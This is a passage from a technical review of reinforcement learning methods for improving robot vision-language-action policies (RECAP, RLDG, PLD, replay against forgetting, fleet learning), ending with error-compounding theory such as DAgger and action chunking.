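Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, while limiting how much the policy can change in each update. It normally learns from new attempts by the current policy, which are difficult to collect on real robots. It also needs the probability of each action, which a flow-matching policy cannot easily calculate, so the team used an approximation.

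The team trained policies with RECAP, AWR and PPO on the same data for folding T-shirts and shorts. RECAP had the highest throughput by a wide margin, while AWR and PPO brought little if any improvement over the starting policy. The AWR policy succeeded fairly often but folded slowly. PPO was stable only with very small updates, and its results were poor.

The comparison partly favoured AWR and PPO because their data included attempts by better policies that RECAP had already trained. But AWR and PPO started from π0.6, which was pretrained without advantage labels, whereas RECAP started from a model pretrained with them. Amin and colleagues report that pretraining with these labels helps even before any practice, so it may account for part of RECAP's lead.

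### RLDG: a small policy as the teacher

Reinforcement learning is much easier with a small network than with a VLA. In *RLDG* (Reinforcement Learning Distilled Generalist), Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small policies with reinforcement learning on short, precise tasks, then used those policies' attempts to teach a generalist. They ran their experiments about a year before RECAP.

The small policy takes as input a low-resolution image from a camera on the robot's wrist, along with the gripper's position, speed and contact forces. It learns with HIL-SERL, a system that lets a person intervene during reinforcement learning. Once it succeeds consistently, it repeats the task to produce training data. Xu and colleagues then use behaviour cloning on these recordings to fine-tune each of two open-source generalists, Octo and the seven-billion-parameter OpenVLA.

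One task was to plug in USB, Ethernet and VGA connectors, which requires accuracy to within a millimetre. Each connector had its own small policy, and one generalist learned from all three. For the VGA connector, OpenVLA reached 100% success after fine-tuning on 45 attempts by the small policy, but needed 300 human demonstrations to do the same.

The numbers 45 and 300 leave out the attempts the small policy needed while it was learning and the effort of the person who intervened. The advantage of RLDG is that the small policy, once trained, can produce many more recordings without further human demonstrations.

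Human demonstrations also seemed to limit how well OpenVLA could handle a connector that was not in its fine-tuning data. It plugged in this USB-C connector 100% of the time after training on 150 attempts by the small policies. When it trained on human demonstrations instead, its success rate levelled off at 90%, even with 900 of them.

The generalist also performed better under new conditions than the small policies it learned from. On four unfamiliar connectors, OpenVLA succeeded in 73 of 80 attempts after RLDG, while the best single small policy succeeded in 49. In a pick-and-place task, the small policy succeeded in all 20 attempts with the familiar object and background. When both changed, it succeeded in only one of 20 attempts, while OpenVLA succeeded in 10 of 20.

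Xu and colleagues also tested why the small policies' recordings were so useful. They took human recordings of an insertion task and replaced each action with the one the small policy would have chosen in the same situation. This closed most of the gap between human and machine data, which suggests that the situations in the recordings mattered less than the actions. People tended to make small, hesitant movements, whereas the small policy moved decisively towards the hole.

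A generalist can have trouble copying a fast teacher. In the pick-and-place task, the small policy released objects as soon as they had cleared the edge of the bowl. The generalist copied this with less precise timing, so some objects bounced out. The generalists were also slower than the small policies. OpenVLA could produce only four commands a second, compared with ten for the small policy.

RLDG can be used for just the hardest step of a task. In an assembly task, people demonstrated how to pick up and carry the part, and a small policy supplied the data for inserting it. Trained on both, OpenVLA succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 when trained on human demonstrations alone.

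### PLD: learning a correction to the generalist

The small policies in RLDG do not use what the generalist already knows. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, keep the generalist in control and train a small network to correct it. They call their method PLD, for Probe, Learn, Distill. The correcting network is a residual policy, and its output is added to the generalist's action:

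$$\bar a_t=a^{\text{base}}_t+a^{\delta}_t,\qquad a^{\delta}_t\in[-\xi,\xi]$$

Here $a^{\text{base}}_t$ is the action from the frozen VLA, $a^{\delta}_t$ is the correction and $\xi$ limits its size. If the VLA moves the gripper towards a mug but stops slightly too far left, the correction can move it to the right. A small limit prevents useful exploration, while a large one lets the robot stray too far from the VLA's behaviour early in training. The best limit ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 across benchmarks.

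The correction learns from a critic, which scores the combined action:

$$Q(s_t,\bar a_t)\ \leftarrow\ r_t+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},\bar a_{t+1})\big]$$

This rule updates the score at one step using the score at the next, so information about a success gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it. The discount factor $\gamma$, 0.99 in these experiments, makes later rewards count for less. The critic can learn from old attempts as well as fresh ones by the current policy. PLD first collects successful attempts by the VLA (50 per task in the simulated comparisons), then trains on equal amounts of data from these attempts and from newer practice, which includes failures.

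A skilled policy rarely gets into trouble, so recordings of it do not show how to recover. In the probing stage of PLD, the VLA therefore controls the robot for a random number of steps before the correction takes effect. The recordings then include recoveries from positions that the VLA itself tends to reach. In simulated tests, longer probing periods improved performance until they covered up to 60% of an attempt, after which performance fell. Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the VLA on the successful attempts collected this way, and the robot no longer needs the correction.

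A test on a real arm shows how much these recoveries can matter. The team first fine-tuned π0 on 200 demonstrations, and the corrections then reached 100% success within two hours of training. After the team fine-tuned π0 on 200 successful attempts, it picked up a cube in all 30 tests. It succeeded in 10 after training on human data, and in 16 after training on data from a reinforcement learning method that did not use the VLA as a guide. The other two versions often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck, and neither dataset included that situation. All three versions inserted a peg in all 30 tests.

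Two robot arms also learned to insert a graphics card into a computer and remove it. The team divided the task into four stages and trained each for up to eight hours. A single policy then repeated the whole cycle for an hour without help, although it sometimes had to retry a stage.

On three suites of the simulated LIBERO benchmark, PLD raised π0's average success rate from 93.4% to 97.2% and OpenVLA's from 91.8% to 99.2%. In SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, it raised Octo's average from 71.8% to 96.6%. The paper's abstract gives a gain of over 50% in SimplerEnv, which matches the result on one of the four tasks (picking up a carrot), but the average gain was 24.9 percentage points.

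Xiao and colleagues also compared equal amounts of PLD data, human demonstrations and π0's own successes. They fine-tuned π0 on a random share of 90 simulated tasks and tested it on all 90.

| Share of tasks used in training | Training data | Success on those tasks | Success on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | PLD | 94% | 24% |
| 10% | Human demonstrations | 80% | 21% |
| 10% | π0's own successes | 52% | 6% |
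| 60% | PLD | 87% | 28% |
| 60% | Human demonstrations | 83% | 29% |
| 60% | π0's own successes | 51% | 6% |
| 100% | PLD | 87% | – |
| 100% | Human demonstrations | 82% | – |
| 100% | π0's own successes | 49% | – |

Fine-tuning π0 on its own successes was much less effective than using either of the other data sources. The published table does not give π0's success rate before fine-tuning, so it does not show whether this helped a little or did harm. PLD data gave the best results on the tasks used in training and was about as good as human demonstrations on other tasks. Human demonstrations were better when the policy had to combine skills into longer tasks after seeing one example of each.

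Fang and colleagues used a similar correction in FIND, the system that practised eight tabletop tasks. Their correction starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the frozen π0.5. One small network handles all eight tasks and receives the instruction as an input. Unlike PLD, FIND keeps using the correction and leaves the VLA unchanged. This avoids the risk that fine-tuning will damage the VLA's other skills, but the VLA learns nothing from the practice.

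### What each method changes and what it needs

| Method | What reinforcement learning changes | What it needs at the start | Use of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The whole VLA | Demonstrations, a VLA pretrained with advantage labels and people to judge attempts | The VLA trains on them, with a label for each action |
| RLDG | A separate small policy for each task | A reward function and a person who can intervene | Only the small policy and its critic learn from them |
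| PLD | A small correction to a frozen VLA | A VLA that sometimes succeeds and an automatic success check | Only the correction and its critic learn from them |

The starting requirements matter most when the VLA is weak. RoboCat's specialist for putting a wooden shape into its hole succeeded in only 6% of attempts after 500 demonstrations. At that rate, collecting 50 successes for PLD would take more than 800 attempts. RLDG would be less affected, because its small policy learns without the VLA. RECAP could get useful actions from human corrections, but an operator would have to spend time providing them.

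PLD and RLDG use reinforcement learning to train small networks, which takes far less computing power and memory than training the full VLA this way. Xiao and colleagues note that even supervised fine-tuning of one version of OpenVLA can need over 60 gigabytes of memory per GPU. Training small networks also avoids the difficulty of improving a flow-matching policy directly with a critic. Both methods still have to fine-tune the VLA at the end, but they do so with ordinary behaviour cloning.

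On real robots, both methods also need a way to score success automatically. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task on examples of success and failure until it was 99% accurate. For the cube task, the shape of a 3D-printed table made manual resets unnecessary. For peg insertion, a person still had to move the hole occasionally to vary the task.

RECAP requires more human effort during practice, but it has handled longer and more varied tasks. Its specialist also has the same form as the original VLA, so there is no separate teacher to copy. None of these studies compared RECAP with RLDG or PLD on the same tasks, and their success rates are not comparable because tasks such as plugging in a connector and folding a shirt fail in very different ways.

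### Putting specialist experience back into a generalist

RECAP's experiments produced a separate specialist for each kind of task. Physical Intelligence later used the specialists' experience to train one generalist, π0.7, which Ai and colleagues announced on 16 April 2026. Its training data include recordings of π*0.6 practising with RECAP. Ai and colleagues describe this as a kind of distillation, in which the generalist acquires the specialists' skills.

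These data mix good and bad attempts, so π0.7 also receives labels for the length of the attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment. People score the quality and mark the mistakes. When the policy runs on the robot, the software sets the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a short duration, much as RECAP always supplies "Advantage: positive".

Without fine-tuning for individual tasks, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes. Ai and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts exposed the model to more situations and made it more robust.

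Two versions of π0.7, one trained without any recordings from autonomous evaluations and the other without the performance labels, did worse than the full model on every task from the π*0.6 experiments, especially in throughput. This is good evidence that the policies' own attempts were useful, but it does not isolate the specialists' contribution, because the excluded recordings also came from other earlier policies.

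A complete loop would train new specialists starting from π0.7. Ai and colleagues suggest autonomous reinforcement learning on new tasks as future work but did not test it.

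## Retraining one generalist on everything collected

After a round of practice, developers have the old training data, some new demonstrations and the specialists' attempts. To train one policy on all of this, they must choose which model to start from, how often to sample each kind of data and which parameters to update. A poor choice can make the policy lose older skills or the specialists' improvements.

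### Forgetting, and how much old data prevents it

Developers can train a new network on the whole dataset, as RoboCat's team did, but this takes the most computing. They can also restart each round from a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model, as RECAP does, or continue from the latest policy. Continuing takes the least computing, especially if training uses only the new data, but it carries the greatest risk that the policy will forget earlier skills.

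Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robots. They taught π0.5 five single-arm tasks in sequence, including stacking bowls, hanging up a cup and folding a towel, with 500 human demonstrations of each. For each new task, they trained the previous policy further, using only that task's demonstrations. On a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for completed steps, the final policy scored 85 on the last task, but 20 on the first and 0 on the second. On average, the score on an earlier task fell 81 points after the policy had learned it. In a similar sequence of five two-arm tasks, the average drop was 69 points.

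Earlier studies in simulation had suggested that large VLAs forget little. Zhu and colleagues think those results were too optimistic because the simulated tasks resemble one another and may have appeared in the models' pretraining data.

The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old recordings into the new training data. Zhu and colleagues kept 100 recordings in total from the earlier single-arm tasks and drew 20% of training batches from them. The final policy then averaged 97 points, with no loss on earlier tasks. The share of batches mattered a great deal:

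| Batches from earlier tasks | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|
| None | −81 points |
| 5% | −21 points |
| 10% | −9 points |
| 20% | +1.5 points |
| 50% | +8.7 points, but new tasks suffered |

The number of stored recordings mattered less. With the share at 20%, about ten recordings in total were enough to prevent forgetting, while a single recording per task led to a nine-point loss.

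When the team alternated between single-arm and two-arm tasks, 20% was no longer enough. Training on single-arm tasks suppressed the movements of the idle arm, and the policy got worse at using both arms. The team raised the share to 30% and sampled two-arm recordings twice as often as single-arm ones. With these changes, the average loss over the full sequence of ten tasks was 2.7 points.

Data preparation can also cause forgetting. A policy outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into joint movements using the range of movement in the training data. If developers recalculate that range for every task, the same output can produce a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results by keeping the first task's range throughout. This works only if that range is wide enough for the later tasks.

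These experiments used human demonstrations. Practice attempts are less consistent, so they may need a different share of replay.

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, tested whether developers could do without the old data. They started with a version of π0 that succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten simulated LIBERO tasks. On five tasks where it was weak, software flagged moments when the policy probably needed help, and an expert demonstrated how to finish from there. The team then compared several ways of training on these recoveries:

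| Training | All ten tasks | Five tasks with new data | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| New data only, very small updates | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| New data only, with a penalty for changing important parameters | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| New data plus all the old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

The penalty comes from a method called elastic weight consolidation, which adds this term to the training loss:

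$$\lambda\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$$

Here $\theta_{0,j}$ is the old value of parameter $j$, $F_j$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that parameter, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Both the penalty and the smaller updates reduced forgetting, but they also hindered learning on the new data.

A policy trained only on the recoveries almost never succeeded, even on the tasks they came from, probably because most recoveries begin partway through a task and so show little about how to start it. Practice data focused on difficult moments could have the same effect if developers leave out the ordinary recordings.

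Replay doesn't always prevent forgetting. *Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that when few demonstrations are stored, an old instruction can trigger a goal that the policy learned later. For example, after learning to put an apple in a drawer, a robot might head for the drawer when asked to put the apple in a bowl. Combining replay with training the new policy to preserve its earlier responses to old instructions reduced forgetting without storing more demonstrations.

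Short but critical movements are also vulnerable to forgetting, because they fill only a few frames of a recording and random sampling rarely selects them. *PHASER* (2026) instead replays data according to the phase of the task. In one sequence of ten tasks, the team rechecked every task learned so far after each new one. The policy with ordinary replay passed 20 of the 55 checks, and the one with phase-aware replay passed all 55. The team chose this example for a demonstration video, so the typical difference may be smaller.

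### Practising up to 144 tasks at once

Replay protects tasks in the dataset, but practice can also change how well a generalist does tasks it has not practised. Korniak and colleagues measured this in simulation with π0.5 on MolmoSpaces, a benchmark in which a robot picks up household objects. Each task is to pick up one object in one scene, such as a spatula in a particular kitchen.

π0.5 practised sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks. The largest set had 12 objects, each in 12 scenes. Before practice, π0.5 succeeded in about 30% of attempts on every set. In each of ten rounds, it attempted every task 20 times, and the team then updated the model. With 144 tasks, this came to 28,800 attempts. The team tested the updated models on the practised tasks, on the same objects in new scenes, and on six objects that were in none of the training sets.

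They compared three methods:

- Filtered fine-tuning copies only the successes.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes 32 action chunks, a critic scores them, and the robot carries out the best one.
- OGPO (off-policy generative policy optimisation) uses a critic to retrain the policy itself.

For a recorded situation $s$, OGPO has the policy generate a group of $G$ possible action chunks. It then compares the critic's score $Q$ for each chunk with the group's average:

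$$\hat A_i=Q(s,a_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}Q(s,a_j)$$

If three chunks score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their advantages are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Training then updates the policy much as PPO does, making the best chunk more likely and the worst less likely. The robot doesn't have to try these chunks, so the policy can learn from many more actions than the recordings contain, provided the critic scores them correctly.

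OGPO, best-of-N and filtered fine-tuning all improved performance on the practised tasks. When the policy practised several tasks, OGPO ended 43–50 percentage points ahead of filtered fine-tuning, and best-of-N ended 15–21 points ahead of it.

Practising a single task made the policy worse with unseen objects and helped at most modestly in new scenes. With more tasks, the critic-based methods improved on the original policy in both settings, by up to 58 points in new scenes and 39 points on unseen objects. Filtered fine-tuning generalised far less. After practice on 64 tasks, its policy was 10.6 points worse than the original on unseen objects.

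When the policy practised with one object in up to 16 scenes, it improved in new scenes but hardly at all with new objects. Practising with up to eight objects, in one scene each, eventually improved both. New objects often need a different grip, while a new scene mainly changes the camera images.

The critic-based methods did best on objects that resembled the practised ones. For example, experience with a spatula helped with a knife. Best-of-N's success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks. The new tasks included soap dispensers and salt and pepper shakers. Best-of-N never changes the policy, so this improvement must have come from the critic.

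Wine bottles were also the main exception to OGPO's lead. After practising 144 tasks, OGPO succeeded with them in only 12% of attempts, well below the original policy. Filtered fine-tuning made the policy much worse with them too. An average gain on unseen objects can therefore hide a large loss on one of them, and leaving the policy unchanged can be safer for objects unlike those in the training data.

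Limiting which parameters change offers some of the same protection. In the 64-task experiment, Korniak and colleagues also ran filtered fine-tuning on only the action-generating part of π0.5. This reduced the drop on unseen objects from 10.6 points to 2.2. But updating the whole model scored more than 12 points higher on the practised tasks and in new scenes, where tuning the action part alone barely improved on the original policy.

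Reusing a critic from earlier practice was less helpful. A critic trained on 64 tasks gave the robot a better start on new tasks than an untrained one, but this advantage disappeared after one round, and the reused critic then did worse. The team suspects the critic had become less able to learn.

Transfer also depends on how closely the tasks are related. On LIBERO, where new tasks often involve different movements and goals, practising up to 64 tasks did not improve performance on the rest. Filtered fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting there, while best-of-N caused very little. The team did not test OGPO in this comparison.

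All of these results come from simulation, where the team could vary objects and scenes precisely. At one minute per attempt, 28,800 attempts would take 480 robot-hours on real machines, not counting resets. Best-of-N would also be slow on a real robot. Choosing among 32 chunks took about half a second, compared with 0.15 seconds to generate one, and the team recommends using eight candidates instead. The experiments included only tasks that π0.5 could already do sometimes, so they don't show whether practice can teach a generalist something it always fails at.

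### One policy for 16 robots

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang and colleagues improved a single policy on 16 real two-armed robots, which worked on eight tasks. Four involved restocking a shop, including its freezer and open cooler. The other four, making tea, fruit juice and cocktails and packing shoes, usually took three to five minutes per attempt.

The training had three stages:

1. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 337 hours of demonstrations.
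2. They applied reinforcement learning to 652 hours of stored recordings. These included the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail.
3. The 16 robots practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of recordings, while training continued on old and new data together.

During the last stage, the robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, data from a finished attempt typically reached the training computers in 41 seconds, and a new policy reached the robots in 38 seconds. Practice and retraining therefore no longer happened in distinct rounds. Operators could still take over when a robot needed help, and their corrections went into the training data.

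About half of each training batch came from the old recordings and half from the new ones. There were about 11 times as many hours of old data, so training sampled each new hour about 11 times as often as each old one. The team updated the whole policy in the second stage. During live practice, they updated only its action-generating part, which preserved what the vision-language part had learned.

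Wang and colleagues train a critic and a value model together. For each situation, the value model predicts the range of scores that the critic gives to the recorded actions. The critic then learns from a high point in that range:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_{\tau}\big(V(s_{t+H})\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the critic's training target, $r_t$ is the reward during a chunk of $H$ actions, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathrm{Quant}_\tau$ is the score that a fraction $\tau$ of the recorded actions do not exceed. Suppose the data contain ten ways to continue after lifting a teapot, seven scoring 0.2 and three scoring 0.9. The average is 0.41, but with $\tau=0.9$ the value is 0.9, because some of the recorded continuations are good. When the model's predictions are uncertain, the software lowers $\tau$ to avoid relying on a lucky score. On the long tasks, this method scored 91%, compared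 with 78% for a version that predicted a single value.

The critic then moves the policy towards better actions, while a fixed copy of the demonstration-trained policy limits how far it can go:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

$\pi_\beta$ is the fixed copy, $Q$ is the critic's score and $\lambda$ controls how much the score counts. An action that the demonstration-trained policy would almost never take stays unlikely unless its score is much higher.

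| Method | Shop tasks | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| HG-DAgger, which imitates successes and corrections | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| *Learning while Deploying*, before live practice | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| *Learning while Deploying*, after live practice | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The 95% average combines success rates on the shop tasks with partial-credit scores on the long tasks. Each step of a long task was scored separately, and a step with a minor flaw or one retry earned half credit. A robot that did each of six steps perfectly 91% of the time would finish the whole task without a flaw only 57% of the time, if the steps were independent.

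Twelve points of the 19-point improvement over demonstrations alone came before live practice, so much of the benefit came from making better use of stored recordings, including failures. Live practice mainly helped with the long tasks. The results don't show how much of that help came from the robots' own attempts and how much from operators' corrections.

RECAP scored lower despite receiving two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. However, the team may have put RECAP at a disadvantage by using one threshold for good actions across all eight tasks instead of RECAP's usual threshold for each task.

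### From two robots to 96

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) measured how results change as more robots contribute. Its training procedure, Collective Experience Learning, combined attempts from up to 96 robots. But it trained a separate policy for each of the five tasks, so the experiment tested sharing experience between robots rather than between tasks.

The team first trained π0 on demonstrations and operators' corrections. The robots then practised for seven to eight hours without further corrections, while people labelled the outcomes and reset the scenes. Training copied only successful attempts but used the failures to decide which parts to copy most often. If a robot failed to close the lid of a phone box, the software took up to three seconds of video and joint positions from just before the failure. It then searched the successful attempts for the ten most similar moments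 and increased their weights:

$$w_i\ \leftarrow\ \rho\,w_i+\sum_{R}\frac{|A_i\cap R|}{H}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of action chunk $A_i$, $R$ is a matching segment and $H$ is the length of a chunk. The constant $\rho$, set to 0.88, gradually reduces old weights. A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5, which rises to 1.44 if the chunk lies entirely within a matching segment and falls to 0.44 if it is unmatched. Training then samples the matching chunk about three times as often as the unmatched one.

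The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not supplied any training data. The table shows success rates by the number of robots that practised.

| Task | Before practice | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 98% | – | 97% | 99% | 99% | – | – | – |
| Fold clothes | 86% | – | 83% | 94% | 98% | – | – | – |
| Charge a phone | 60% | 40% | 90% | 95% | 98% | – | – | – |
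| Assemble a stool | 82% | – | – | 75% | 93% | 93% | – | – |
| Pack a phone | 79% | – | 51% | 71% | 87% | 93% | 95% | 98% |

On every task, the policy trained with the smallest fleet ended up performing worse than it had at the start, although the differences for flowers and clothes could be due to chance. The team suggests that small fleets did not collect enough varied successes to match their failures. Another possible cause is forgetting, because this stage of training left out the earlier demonstrations and corrections. The team did not test whether replaying them would have helped.

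Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having more robots and how much from having more attempts. Small differences between robots do seem to matter. When the team trained the policy on demonstrations and then on corrections from a single robot, success on the test robots fell from 16% to 1% for charging a phone and from 63% to 2% for assembling a stool. The policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and its operator's habits.

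Using failures to choose what to copy was also important. With 16 robots packing phones, this method reached 87%. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning, which samples all successes equally, reached 64%, 15 points below the starting policy.

The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in one day. A fault interrupted at least one robot every 22 minutes on average, but the others kept working, and only 1.3% of total robot time was lost to faults. The team estimated that the robots would have made only a third as many attempts if every robot had to finish an attempt before each update.

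On phone packing, the policy also outperformed one trained with RECAP, which reached 75%. But the RECAP policy had only one round of training, with 458 new attempts, so the amount of data may explain much of the difference.

### When a generalist beats its specialists

A generalist can do better than its specialists when tasks share skills and training preserves older skills. Zhu and colleagues compared their replay-trained generalists with separate specialists for the same tasks. The specialists averaged 87 points on single-arm tasks and 88 on two-arm tasks, while the generalists averaged 97 on both. Most of the single-arm difference came from folding a towel, where the specialist scored 52 and the generalist 96. The generalist did better on all five two-arm tasks.

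Training on all tasks together from the start did worse, averaging 83 points with the same number of training steps as replay. Zhu and colleagues think the tasks interfered with one another. But on the single-arm tasks, nearly all of the shortfall came from one task, pressing a button, and the team used only one random seed, so the result is weak evidence that learning tasks in sequence is generally better.

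Specialists have the advantage when the robot will do only the task it practised. Korniak and colleagues found that specialists did slightly better on their own tasks than policies that had practised many. The gap was larger on LIBERO, where the tasks had less in common. After practice on 64 LIBERO tasks, best-of-N barely improved on the original policy. A specialist's gain can also disappear when the generalist is trained to imitate its recordings, as happened with RoboCat in stacking blue on green.

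The generalist is more useful when objects and scenes keep changing. It can also take fewer steps to train. For 16 tasks, one shared best-of-N run reached similar performance to 16 separate runs in about a third as many steps.

Neither real-fleet study compared a generalist with specialists. Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for eight tasks, and the team with 96 robots trained only specialists. For a robot that repeats one demanding task all day, keeping the specialist is safer until the generalist matches it in tests on that task. For a robot in a home or shop, slightly worse performance on a practised task may be acceptable if the generalist handles unfamiliar objects better.

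## Errors that compound within a task and between rounds

Because errors compound, a policy can copy its demonstrator almost perfectly and still fail often. If the gripper closes slightly too far left and tips over a mug, the policy has to act on camera images unlike any in its training data. In a self-improvement loop, mistakes can also pass from one policy to the next through the recordings used for retraining.

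### How one slip leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast these errors can grow with the length of a task. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 (all is well) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert who gave the demonstrations. The error rate $\epsilon$ is the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

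$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+T^{2}\epsilon$$

The proof splits a run at the policy's first mistake. Before that mistake, the policy does what the expert would have done, so it meets the same situations and its measured error rate applies. The probability that it has made a mistake by any given step is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake costs 1, so each step adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected cost, and $T$ steps add at most $T^2\epsilon$.

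With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 200² × 0.001, or the equivalent of 40 completely wasted steps, even though the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. The average loss reaches 40 steps only if all the risk falls on the first step. If the risk is the same at every step and the robot never recovers, it makes a mistake in 18% of attempts and wastes about 19 steps on average. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

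### DAgger and the value of expert labels

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because the expert rarely gets into trouble. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects labels where the learner needs them:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
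2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat from step 2.

If a policy has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself, then

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the expert starts in control of the whole task, and the policy takes over one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most $u\epsilon$, so $T$ of them add at most $uT\epsilon$.

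For the same 200 steps and error rate of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 if $u$ is 1, compared with 40 for plain behaviour cloning. If the expert needs about five steps to correct a mistake, $u$ is about 5 and the bound is about 1. If a mistake is irreversible, such as breaking the mug, $u$ can be as high as 200, which raises the bound to 40 again.

The two error rates are measured on different situations, and a rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach on the learner's own, which are more varied than the expert's. DAgger's full guarantee also adds a constant that does not grow with $T$ and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. It assumes a strongly convex training loss, which large neural networks generally do not have.

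DAgger worked well in two video games. In a racing game, training on more laps by a human driver did not stop the learner's kart from falling off the track, because the laps were all similar and did not show how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck right next to obstacles, while DAgger's policy learned to get unstuck.

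### Continuous movements and action chunks

Both bounds count each action as either right or wrong. This suits button presses but not robot joint angles, where a prediction of 30.01 degrees counts as an error if the recorded angle is 30. Nearly every action is then an error, and the bounds become useless. Theories of robot control have to use the distance between the predicted action and the expert's instead.

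Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors measured this way can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a small push quickly dies away. In their proof, the demonstrations fit two systems, and the learner cannot tell which one it faces. The expert's behaviour in one system would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert.

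The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on that state. It does not cover policies that use action chunks, and it does not hold if the demonstrations are varied enough. If the system is unstable, however, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from the expert's recordings.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. Many robot arms are roughly stable in this sense because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards its commanded position. For less stable systems, the researchers recommend adding noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations. The expert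 then has to correct the disturbances, so the recordings show how to recover, and nobody has to label the learner's mistakes afterwards.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether action chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. They used "delayed" policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier.

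| Simulated tasks | One action at a time | Action chunks | Delayed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 20% | 89% | 87% |
| Robomimic, hang up a tool | 28% | 75% | 52% |

On LIBERO, the delayed policies did about as well as action chunks, even though they did not make fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an earlier observation has had less time to drift from the training data, so a prediction based on it can be more accurate. Chunks can also reproduce pauses, such as the brief stop people often make after grasping a drawer handle. A policy that receives only the current image cannot determine how long it has been waiting. On Robomimic, chunks had a further advantage, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to combining predictions made from several delays.

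In their theory, the worst-case error for robots whose actions are target positions grows roughly as $T^2\epsilon$ with single actions and as $T^2\epsilon/k$ with chunks of $k$ actions, where $\epsilon$ now measures distance from the expert's action. Chunks therefore slow the growth of errors, but a robot does not learn from them what to do after the mug has tipped over.

### What a policy's own attempts leave out

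During practice, the robot records the situations that its policy's own mistakes lead to. Demonstrations leave these situations out, which *Physical AI* describes as a limitation of every variant of behaviour cloning. But practice data pairs each unfamiliar situation with whatever the policy tried, rather than with what an expert would have done, as in DAgger.

Keeping only the successes doesn't solve the problem of compounding errors. Suppose a policy knocks the mug in 30 of 100 attempts, recovers in three of them, and succeeds in the other 70. Filtered fine-tuning will train on 73 successes, of which only three contain a recovery. The 27 failures contain none. Advantage labels and critics don't help much with recoveries that the policy never makes.

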